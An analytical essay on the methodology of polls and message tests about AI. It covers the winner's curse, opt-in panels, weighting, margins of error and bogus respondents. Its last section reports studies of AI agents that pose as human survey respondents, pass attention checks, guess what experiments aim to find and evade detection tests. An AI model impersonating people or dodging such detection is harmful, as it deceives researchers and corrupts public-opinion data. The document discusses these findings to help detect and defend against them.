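A researcher can run the experiment with fewer people by asking their opinion before the message as well as after it, and adjusting for the first answer. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the experiment needs only 36% as many people. The drawback is that the earlier question may lead people to guess what the researcher hopes to find.

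Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose a message really raises support by three points and the sponsor compares two groups of 250 people. A difference has to reach almost nine points to be statistically significant, so any significant increase must be at least about three times the true effect, even if the sponsor acted honestly.

### The luck of the winning message

Testing many messages makes the exaggeration worse, because the sponsor looks at the one that did best, and that message probably owes some of its lead to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If eighteen messages are all equally good, the top scorer will on average be about 1.8 standard errors above the mean.

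Suppose each of eighteen messages truly raises support by two points and 500 people see each one. If baseline support is 50%, the standard error of each group's result is about 2.2 points, so the winner will on average appear to be about four points better than the rest. The sponsor would announce that the winning message raises support by six points, when it really raises it by two, the same as the other seventeen. In a second test with new people, the winner's result would probably fall back towards the others.

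This kind of luck is a smaller problem for the Seismic test because each message was shown thousands of times. Under the simple scoring method, chance would put the best of eighteen equal messages only about two to four points ahead. Swayable's report, however, compares the top 10% of advertisements on each issue and concludes that the best ones can persuade people on any topic. That conclusion is vulnerable to the winner's curse, because on every issue some advertisements will reach the top 10% partly by luck, and their scores will be too high.

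### What campaigns learned from 617 advertisements

How much damage the winner's curse does depends on how much messages really differ. The best evidence comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which covers every experiment of a certain kind that Swayable ran for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The 146 experiments tested 617 video advertisements, all supporting Democrats or opposing Republicans. Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement. Because the set of experiments was complete, campaigns couldn't hide advertisements that had failed.

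The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 contests, 1.2 points in the 2020 contests below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After removing chance variation, the researchers estimated that the true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrected the first of these from the 1.5 printed in the article. An advertisement could therefore easily be 50% more effective than average, but in most contests the difference would be a point or less.

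These figures make it possible to estimate how much of a winner's lead is real. If the true effects have a standard deviation of *τ* and each result has a standard error of *s*, the share of the variation between results that reflects true differences is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

With the 0.5 points from the 2020 contests and the 2.2-point standard error from the eighteen-message example, the share is about 5%. The winner would seem about four points better than average, but its expected true advantage would be only 0.2 points. Testing each message on 10,000 people would raise the share to half and the expected advantage to about 0.6 points, but would require 180,000 interviews. Opinions about AI are less settled than opinions about presidential candidates, so AI messages may differ more and need smaller samples. Even so, a test with a few hundred people per message could reliably find the best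 one only if the true differences were large.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that such experiments are worth the money for a large campaign. In their simulations, a Senate campaign does best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing advertisements. That conclusion suits Swayable, which employs three of the eight authors. The researchers also assume that an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey will do 50% better on television. Nobody has properly tested this, and they estimate in their appendix that effects are about 100 times as large in surveys as in the field.

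Their most important finding for AI messages is that the features of successful advertisements changed from one set of contests to another. The researchers checked tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics or consultants consider important. In 39 comparisons across the three sets of contests, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant relationship with success. "Pushy" advertisements improved people's opinions of candidates in both sets of 2020 contests, but they didn't consistently win more votes.

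Within a single set of contests, the features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on voting intentions (corrected in the errata from 32%). But a campaign can't count on the same features working next time. Before treating advice such as "talk about jobs" or "use fear" as a rule, a sponsor would need to see it succeed in several tests, at different times and with different writers.

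### Professional judgement is no substitute

A sponsor that can't afford large experiments might rely on experienced staff to pick the best messages. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested that kind of judgement. The researchers collected 172 messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, and measured their effects in a randomised experiment. The experiment had 23,167 participants, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects.

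Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have larger effects than they did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Experience and expertise didn't help either. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages. The sample was 72% Democratic, so the results may apply less to Republican consultants.

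With fewer than 400 observations per message, noise in the measured effects would make any forecaster look less accurate, but it would affect both groups. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all three groups overestimated them. Experts may do better with a few messages on a subject they know well. AI risk could be such a subject, but that would need to be tested.

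Experts' weak judgement also affects tests that don't ask them to predict anything, because somebody has to write the sentences about existential risk, or the opposition's script, before respondents can rate them. If professionals can barely tell strong messages from weak ones, the messages they test are close to a random sample of those they might have written. Seismic's October 2025 test, in which messages about existential risk lost to messages about jobs, had only three sentences about existential risk. Its writers also could not have used the story of an AI model that had escaped, which Engagious told people about ten months later.

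## Opt-in online panels and what they can represent

AIPI collected the 1,007 interviews for its June 2026 survey in two days through Cint Exchange, a marketplace where panel companies sell access to people who have signed up to take surveys. Blue Rose Research, YouGov and many academic experimenters also rely on volunteers, because recruiting a random sample is slower and costs far more.

The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, nobody can work out that chance, partly because some people belong to several panels and most belong to none.

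### From sign-up to finished interview

Maria, an invented respondent, is a 41-year-old nurse in Ohio. She joins a website that offers gift cards for surveys and fills in a profile with her age, sex, education and postcode. The company that runs the site lists its members on an exchange. A pollster then orders, say, 1,000 likely voters, with quotas that limit how many can be men, graduates or over 65. When Maria next looks for a survey, the exchange checks her profile against the open orders. She gets questions about AI if the pollster still needs women in their forties, but may get a survey on another topic if that quota is full.

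To take the AI survey, Maria had to be online, come across the site, decide the reward was worth her time and log in on the right day. Each step leaves people out, and quotas only control how many people of each type end up in the sample.

After the interviews, the pollster weights the answers. If people under 30 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each one counts double, and everyone else counts for slightly less than one person. AIPI weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting by vote is valuable on a political subject because a sample with too many Democrats could otherwise distort every result.

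Weighting works if the volunteers resemble the other people in their group. On AI they might not, because people who take online surveys for gift cards may also use AI more than others of the same age and education. Suppose 15% of the public uses AI every day but 35% of a panel does, and that 45% of daily users and 65% of everyone else support a pause in AI development. True support is 62%, but the panel gives 58%. Weighting the panel to have the right share of nurses, graduates and Trump voters won't remove that error unless those traits explain why the panel has more daily users.

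The error in this example goes against a sponsor that wants regulation. That direction is plausible because Bryson Gillette found that 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, one of the highest shares of any group. But panels may also attract people who are short of money and worry more than most about losing their jobs, which could push the results the other way. No published AI poll shows which effect is larger.

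YouGov has its own panel and chooses from it more carefully. YouGov (2026) describes drawing a random sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to guide the make-up of its own sample, but the people who answer its questions are still volunteers. CBS News (2026), which uses YouGov for its polls, called its May sample on AI "nationally representative". That is a fair description of the sample's age, sex, race, education and past vote, but only an assumption about its other characteristics.

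### What a reported margin of error hides

Weighting has a cost even when it works. If some people count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on a few answers and becomes less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting or sample design increases the variance of an estimate over simple random sampling. For weighting alone, it is approximately

1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

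CBS News (2026) publishes the figures needed to calculate its poll's effective sample size. The weights in its May poll of 2,064 adults ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a design effect of about 1.6 and an effective sample of roughly 1,300.

AIPI doesn't publish its weights, but its margin of error shows roughly how much they reduce precision. AIPI reports a margin of 4.2 points, while the simple formula gives 3.1. The gap implies a design effect of about 1.85 (the square of 4.2/3.09), and so an effective sample of about 540. Part of the loss probably comes from AIPI's decision to give less weight to people who failed attention checks. AIPI's earlier work shows the same practice. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January survey of 2,830 likely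 voters, gives a margin of 2.4 points, while the simple formula gives 1.8.

Probability samples need this correction too. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's margin was 3.5 points for 1,202 adults (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also publishes its design effect, 1.67.

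Other pollsters report the margin of error for a simple random sample, which doesn't account for weighting or recruitment. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2025), a general political poll, describes recruiting from several opt-in panels and weighting by up to eleven characteristics, plus people's propensity to be online, but its margin of 1.99 points isn't adjusted for either step.

| Poll | Recruitment | People | Reported margin | Simple random margin | Effective sample implied |
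|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | Opt-in | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 540 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Opt-in | 2,064 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1,300 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Probability panel | 2,140 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1,140 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Random telephone numbers | 1,202 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 780 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Probability panel | 1,320 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 790 |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, October 2025 | Opt-in | 2,413 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2,413 |
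| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Text message and panel | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | Online, source not given | 1,005 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1,005 |

Margins of error are not a fair way to rank these polls. Harvard CAPS/Harris and Bryson Gillette report the smallest margins and AIPI the largest, but AIPI calculated its margin properly, by accounting for the effect of weighting. If Bryson Gillette's weights varied as much as AIPI's, its margin would be about 3 points rather than 2.2.

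Rosenblatt's memo for the Chamber of Commerce doesn't mention weighting. The margin of error of 3.09 percentage points is correct for 1,005 unweighted interviews, but without weighting, nothing has corrected any imbalance in who answered. If Bold Decision did weight the interviews, the margin is too small.

### "All respondents were randomly selected"

In its methods note for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette says that interviews took place "online via SMS and panel" and that "All respondents were randomly selected." The second statement could mean that the firm drew mobile numbers at random from a near-complete list and texted a survey link to each. That would be a probability sample, though probably one with a low response rate. It could also mean that the firm invited panel members at random, but because panel members are volunteers, their answers would represent the panel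 rather than the public.

The note doesn't name the list or the panel, or give the number of interviews from each. Without those details, nobody can calculate any respondent's chance of selection, so the survey doesn't qualify as a probability sample based on what its sponsor has published. Some slides also describe shares of "voters", although the survey was of adults. That may be a mistake, or the telephone numbers may have come from a voter list, which would leave out everyone who isn't registered.

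The results may still be right. The claim of random selection matters because nothing else justifies printing a 2.2-point margin of error without qualification.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Even a correctly calculated margin of error covers only the variation from one sample to the next. CBS News explains this more clearly than most, warning that its margin excludes "potential selection bias in panel participation". If the same kinds of people always stay away from panels, every sample will be wrong in the same direction.

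The typical total error combines the two as

√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose the volunteers differ from the public by five points on some question. AIPI's standard error is about 2.1 points, so its typical total error would be 5.4 points. If AIPI interviewed ten times as many people, that error would fall only to 5.0 points, while the published margin of error would shrink to 1.3.

The size of the bias therefore matters more than the margin of error, but nobody can calculate the bias from the poll itself. Researchers estimate it by asking panels about facts the government already measures well, such as whether people smoke or receive certain benefits.

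### Panels compared with known facts

The most useful of these comparisons is *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), by Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of Pew Research Center. They asked the same questions of about 5,000 people in each of three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, then compared the weighted answers with 28 benchmarks. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. Because the samples were so large, little of either error is due to chance.

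Errors were much larger than average for some groups. Among adults under 30 and among Hispanic adults, the opt-in samples were off by about 11 points on average. Some of this error comes from people who answer carelessly or lie about who they are, rather than from honest but unrepresentative volunteers.

An earlier Pew study by Mercer, Lau and Courtney Kennedy, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), tested a range of statistical weighting methods and found that even the best could not remove most of the bias. Which characteristics the researchers weighted on mattered more than which method they used, and adding political characteristics to the usual demographics helped. AIPI and CBS both weight on past vote, so they already apply the most useful part of these findings.

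Benchmark studies can only test questions of fact, which limits them as evidence about opinion polls. No official record shows how many Americans want a law on AI. An opt-in panel that overstates the number of people on benefits may be quite accurate on AI safety, or even less accurate than it is on benefits. Accuracy may also depend on the supplier. Cruz and colleagues found more acquiescence on Lucid/Cint, where AIPI gets its respondents, than on a better panel, so AIPI's samples may be worse than a typical opt-in panel on some questions.

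If AIPI's figures were off by six points, roughly the average error Pew found, its main findings would still hold. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and no plausible selection bias would reverse that. AIPI's finding that voters preferred a data center with guardrails to a local ban, by 47% to 38%, is much less secure. If the first figure were five points too high and the second five points too low, the ban would be ahead.

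AIPI's results by age deserve the most caution. AIPI calls age "the widest demographic split in the study". Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Some difference is likely, because a 32-point gap is large and young people use AI more. But opt-in panels measure young people least accurately, and the true gap could easily be ten points wider or narrower.

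In 2023 AIPI checked its results by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and it reports that the results "tracked closely". This is reassuring about AIPI's fieldwork, because YouGov controls its panel and has a long public record. But YouGov's respondents are also volunteers. If both panels underrepresent people who dislike computers, their results will match and both be wrong. A stronger check would be to repeat the questions on a probability panel such as AP-NORC's.

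### Probability samples lose people too

A probability sample starts with a random draw, but most of the people drawn don't take part, so in that sense those who answer are also volunteers. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a household recruitment rate of 24.9% for its AmeriSpeak panel, and 29.7% of the panel members invited to that survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

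AP-NORC's panel still differs from opt-in panels in two important ways. First, AP-NORC chooses whom to invite, so people who would never look for a survey website can get into the panel, and 53 of the 1,165 people in the July survey answered by telephone. Second, AP-NORC knows whom it invited, so it can study who dropped out. Pew's average error of 2.6 points suggests that recruiting this way is worthwhile but doesn't make the samples perfect.

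The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) dials telephone numbers generated at random. For a survey in May 2026, live interviewers called landlines and mobile phones in English or Spanish. Quinnipiac overstates the method's fairness when it promotes it as the best way to give everyone "an equal chance of being selected", because a person with two numbers has about twice the chance of a person with one, and a person who never answers unknown callers has little chance of taking part.

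### The polls of autumn 2026

AP-NORC polled American adults on AI from September 24 to 28, 2026, and Quinnipiac did so from September 24 to 27. CBS News had published an AI poll on September 18. None of the three works for a side in the debate over regulation, so their results can be used to check the sponsored polls.

All three found that the public wants AI to develop more slowly. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its result as a wish to slow development but not stop it.

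AP-NORC's 64% and Quinnipiac's combined 77% differ by 13 points, well beyond chance, even though both polls used probability samples in almost the same week. The most likely cause is the question wording. AP-NORC asked for a judgement about speed, while Quinnipiac asked for a recommendation to companies, and someone who is content with today's pace may still pick "slow down" as the cautious choice. The gap is larger than the average error that Pew found in opt-in samples, so differences in wording can matter more than differences in recruitment for AI polls.

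The sponsored polls look fairly accurate when compared with polls that use roughly similar wording. Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is not far from the 21% in AIPI's June survey who preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards, and both polls offered a milder option. Bryson Gillette reported that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe, but respondents judged that pause on its own. The Future of Life Institute therefore could not fairly use the figure to show that most Americans prefer a pause to regulation.

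The university's poll found more support for mandatory safety rules than the campaigners' poll did. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9% opposed. AIPI had found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed. The rules differ, and the Hugging Face incident in July had put AI safety in the news. People also tend to say "not sure" more often when it is an option on a screen than when they have to volunteer it to an interviewer. The gap therefore doesn't prove that AIPI's panel understates support, but the comparison makes it very hard to argue that opt-in panels produced the majorities for regulation.

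The most similarly worded questions are about safety and innovation. Claims Journal reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, that names no sponsor. It asked whether respondents prioritised safety or innovation, and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. The five-point difference in support for safety is about as large as chance alone could produce with two samples of this size.

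Party differences also depend more on the question than on the sample. AIPI reports that "partisan differances are negligible" on its main safety items, including an off switch and proof of control. AP-NORC's probability sample partly supports this, since similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to treat human control of AI as an important priority. But in the same survey, 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap in an opt-in sample, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Campaigners can therefore claim bipartisan support for some AI safety policies, but Democrats are more alarmed about AI than Republicans.

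Polls word their questions about extinction too differently for the results to be compared across samples. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, so its overall figure must be well below 73% unless moderates worry far more than liberals do. Quinnipiac's wording is milder because it asks about a threat to survival, and only a potential one. Quinnipiac also used interviewers, and some people may find it awkward to tell a stranger that they aren't concerned about human survival. The wording, the interviewers or the samples could each explain the gap.

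Two probability samples can also disagree, as polls on data centers show. Quinnipiac found 65% of respondents opposed to a data center in their community in March and 72% in September, according to Claims Journal. Annenberg found 61% opposed in June and July. Opposition was rising over this period, so Annenberg's figure should have been higher than Quinnipiac's in March.

### Why experiments survive a poor sample

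Researchers who run randomised experiments on opt-in panels have a good answer to much of this criticism. They compare two groups drawn from the same volunteers rather than measure how many people support something, and whatever is peculiar about the volunteers affects both groups equally.

Suppose a leaflet about AI systems that nobody can switch off raises support for a pause by two points among daily AI users and six points among everyone else. The average effect is 5.4 points in the public, where 15% are daily users, and 4.6 points in the panel, where 35% are. The panel's estimate of the leaflet's effect is off by less than one point, even though its estimate of the level of support was off by four.

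The argument depends on the leaflet having a similar effect on different people. If it lowered support by four points among daily users, because they found it ridiculous, the true effect would be 4.5 points and the panel would show 2.5, a serious error for a campaign comparing messages.

Replications suggest that convenience samples usually produce effects similar to those in nationally representative samples. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 pairs of experiments, with one experiment in each pair run on a nationally representative sample and the other on a convenience sample. The results corresponded closely, mainly because the treatments had much the same effect on most kinds of people. Coppock and Oliver McClellan (2019) then tested Lucid, now part of Cint, and found that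 experiments there also matched national results well.

In *The generalizability of online experiments conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kyle Peyton, Gregory Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 earlier designs on Lucid between March and July 2020. The effects nearly always went in the expected direction but were somewhat smaller than in the earlier studies. They attributed this to a larger share of inattentive respondents, who can't be affected by a message they haven't read.

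This evidence supports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk raise people's concern, even though their participants came from Prolific. It gives weaker support to any precise estimate of the effect's size. The evidence comes mostly from published academic experiments, often with strong treatments such as a change in how a policy is described, whereas a campaign choosing between two leaflets is looking for a difference of a point or two. A panel that gives the right direction for every large effect can still rank the leaflets wrongly.

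AI may also be a harder case than most of the subjects in those replications. People who use chatbots every day and people who have never tried one could react differently to a claim about what AI can do. Engagious saw something like this when its participants, because they used AI themselves, rejected the line about it making people dumber. A researcher can check for this difference by recording how much each person uses AI before showing the message, and comparing the message's effect on heavy and light users. If the effects are similar, an excess of heavy users in the panel does little to distort the result.

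The defence doesn't apply to results without a comparison group. AIPI's 86% for an off switch and Rosenblatt's 28% for SB 1047 are levels of support, so any peculiarity of the volunteers directly affects the figure. Seismic's MaxDiff scores are relative, but a panel with too many people worried about their jobs would still rank messages about jobs too high.

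## Inattentive, dishonest and automated respondents

Opt-in panels can be unrepresentative of the public, and some of their members also click through surveys without reading them. Others lie about who they are so that they qualify, or give whatever answers get them to the reward fastest. Researchers have recently begun to worry that software is also answering in place of people.

These problems need different remedies. A shorter text may help a tired respondent pay attention, but it won't stop someone in another country from claiming to live in Ohio, or stop an AI model from filling in the survey.

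### The arithmetic of careless answers

Suppose a share *q* of respondents pick at random among five options and everyone else answers truthfully. An option that a share *p* of people would truly choose then appears in the poll as

(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*/5

Suppose a question has five options and 10% of respondents answer at random. If 1% of people are certain that AI will wipe out humanity, the poll will show 2.9% (0.9% from sincere answers and 2% from random ones), nearly three times the true share. A view that 60% of people hold will appear as 56%. Random answers pull every option towards 20%, so the poll will overstate beliefs held by less than 20% of people and understate more common ones.

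The most extreme answers about AI risk are often rare enough for random clicking to matter. In Johanna's experiment, 2% of the group that read no article gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings. If a tenth of the group had clicked at random, those people would account for about 1.4 of the two percentage points, and only about 0.6% of the careful respondents would have chosen that rating.

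In an experiment, random answering makes a message's effect look smaller than it is. If a share *q* of respondents answer at random, they add *q*/5 to measured support in both groups, which cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's. The measured effect is therefore the true effect multiplied by (1 − *q*). If 10% answer at random, a message that raises support by five points will seem to raise it by 4.5. If 18% do, the researcher needs about 50% more respondents to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

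Some careless respondents agree with everything instead of choosing at random, which is more extreme than ordinary acquiescence. If a share *y* of respondents do this, a belief truly held by a share *p* appears to be held by (1 − *y*)*p* + *y*. With *y* at 10%, a belief held by 1% appears as 10.9%, and one held by 60% appears as 64%. These respondents also shrink treatment effects, because they agree with or without the message.

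In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong. When Pew put the statement to a probability sample, only 3% of young people agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Random clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if random clickers agreed 40% of the time, they would have to make up 46% of the young respondents to turn 3% into 20%. Respondents who always agreed, rather than clicking at random, would have to make up only about 18%.

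The 9% of Americans who told Rethink Priorities that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years could include some careless respondents too. Careless answers affect large majorities much less. AIPI found 86% support for an off switch. If 10% of its respondents had agreed with everything, true support would be 84%. If the same 10% had chosen at random among "agree", "disagree" and "not sure", true support would be 92%.

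### People who skip the message

A respondent can skip a long message and still answer the next question honestly. These respondents don't distort the level of support, but they reduce the message's measured effect, just as people who answer at random do.

Longer messages probably lose more readers. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, varied the length of question texts in a German probability panel and found that attention was closely linked to length. Opt-in panels very likely have the same problem, since it appears even in a carefully recruited panel.

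Suppose an article about losing control of AI raises support for a shutdown law by six points among people who read it, but 40% skip it. A single sentence raises support by four points among those who read it, and 5% skip it. The experiment will show an effect of 3.6 points for the article and 3.8 for the sentence, so the sentence will rank higher. That ranking may be right for a leaflet, since people skip leaflets too, but it would be wrong for a speech to an audience that has come to listen.

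Inattention can't easily explain why existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's MaxDiff test. Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, and some probably stopped reading before the end. But people who pick at random are as likely to choose a message as best as they are to choose it as worst, which pulls all the scores towards zero without favouring any theme. So the true gap in scores between jobs and existential risk may have been wider than published.

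### How common bogus respondents are

Pew calls people who make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They flagged people who took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several written answers that didn't match the questions, or approved of everything. These respondents made up 4% to 7% of the samples from three opt-in sources and a crowdsourcing site, but 1% of the samples from two panels that recruited by post.

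The flagged respondents gave oddly positive answers, with 78% approving of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approving of Barack Obama's health care law. Some seemed to think they were reviewing a product. Others, when asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington.

Many respondents who look like bots are people trying to make a living. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes social networks where people share tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts selling worker accounts. Many of these survey-takers were abroad and spoke little English.

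The evidence about Lucid, now part of Cint, bears more directly on AIPI's polls. *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020* (Ternovski and Orr, 2022) combined studies with 152,967 respondents from January 2020 to June 2021. It found a significant increase in people failing attention checks, which are items that only someone reading carefully will answer as instructed. Those who failed also gave less reliable information about themselves and less stable answers. The paper found some evidence that these respondents weakened experimental effects, and advised Lucid users to consider repeating any study that had found no effect.

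*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 people from Cint's Lucid Marketplace in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. The questions would have a 94% chance of catching someone who answered yes or no at random, but they would miss a dishonest person who guessed that they were traps.

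Pew let everyone finish the survey so that it could compare three ways of removing bad respondents. One was to use a commercial prescreening service, which gave people a short test and checked their devices. Another was to look for each person's name and address in a voter file, a national database of registered voters.

| Screening method | Removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of being listed first |
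|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter file match | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Matching respondents to a voter file made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. People who refused to give their name and address were much less likely to be bogus than people who agreed, and some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter. Prescreening did about as well as the trap questions, but a pollster who relied on it would lose nearly half the sample.

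The last column matters for close results, such as the nine-point lead of a data center with guardrails over a local ban in AIPI's survey. If AIPI always listed the guardrails option first, a seven-point advantage would account for most of that lead. Showing the options in random order removes the bias from the total, even if careless respondents remain in the sample. AIPI promises "neutral ordering" in its methods note but doesn't explain the term there.

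Bogus respondents also interfere with weighting. In Mercer's survey, taken just after the 2024 election, people who gave nonsensical or unsuitable written answers reported voting for Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points more than other respondents did. In an earlier Pew study that asked about 2020, people who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden, so bogus respondents seem to pick whoever won. AIPI and the Seismic Foundation both weight by 2024 vote, which allows people who falsely claim to have voted for Trump to stand in for real Trump voters. On agree/disagree questions, that could make Trump voters look slightly keener on AI safety than they are.

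### AI agents that answer surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI system could complete surveys convincingly. He built a program that took on an invented identity and kept its answers consistent with it. The program made ten errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. Using it to complete a survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey paid $1.50.

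Westwood also calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 such respondents per poll to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election, with samples averaging about 1,600 people. So few would be enough because the races were almost tied. In AIPI's poll, before weighting, it would take about 90 extra answers to erase the lead of guardrails over a local data center ban, but about 700 to erase the lead of mandatory standards over no regulation. An attacker would also have to get the false respondents into the sample.

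AI agents could exaggerate the effects that message tests measure, whereas random answers weaken them. Westwood's program often inferred what an experiment was meant to find and gave answers to match. In one replication, 57% of its answers supported an American military strike on a non-democracy and 23% supported one on a democracy, a gap of 34 points. Among human respondents in an earlier version, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of nine points. If AI agents like this one had made up a tenth of the sample, the measured gap would have risen to 11.5 points. A campaign could mistake a similar increase for evidence that its message was persuasive.

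Westwood didn't show how many AI agents were already taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one questionnaire is much easier than joining a panel, keeping up a believable account and passing the firm's checks for months. They also distinguish independent agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. These are fair points, although one of the five authors works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is too broad, because Westwood published the code for generating answers and withheld only the scripts for submitting them.

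People probably often use chatbots to help with written survey answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, and it is only weak evidence about multiple-choice answers. But when a sponsor asks people to explain why a message worries them, the reasons they give may come from a chatbot.

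Prolific funded its own study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The flagged answers were worse than chatbots' answers to the same survey, so they probably came from older, simpler bots. Westwood declined to take part and pointed out that outsiders couldn't test the tool.

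The best independent evidence is from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they surveyed in person. Some tests were useless because many people failed them. The researchers kept five that AI agents often failed and people rarely did, and flagged any respondent who failed at least one.

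The checks flagged 2.4% of people surveyed in person as possible AI agents, compared with 6% on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint's Theorem service and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Theorem figure comes from nine of 76 respondents, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. AIPI used a different Cint service, Cint Exchange. A flag doesn't prove that a respondent was an AI agent, because a person who looks up or pastes in answers may also fail the checks.

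A minor finding in the study is the most worrying one for polls about AI. The researchers asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and flagged respondents gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for everyone else. On Mechanical Turk, removing them lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people surveyed in person. People who use AI to take surveys would naturally defend the practice, so the gap may be smaller on questions about regulation. Still, automated answers may not be neutral on questions about AI.

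One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the researchers never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the reward was $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted to make money, but not necessarily someone who wanted to change the result of a poll.

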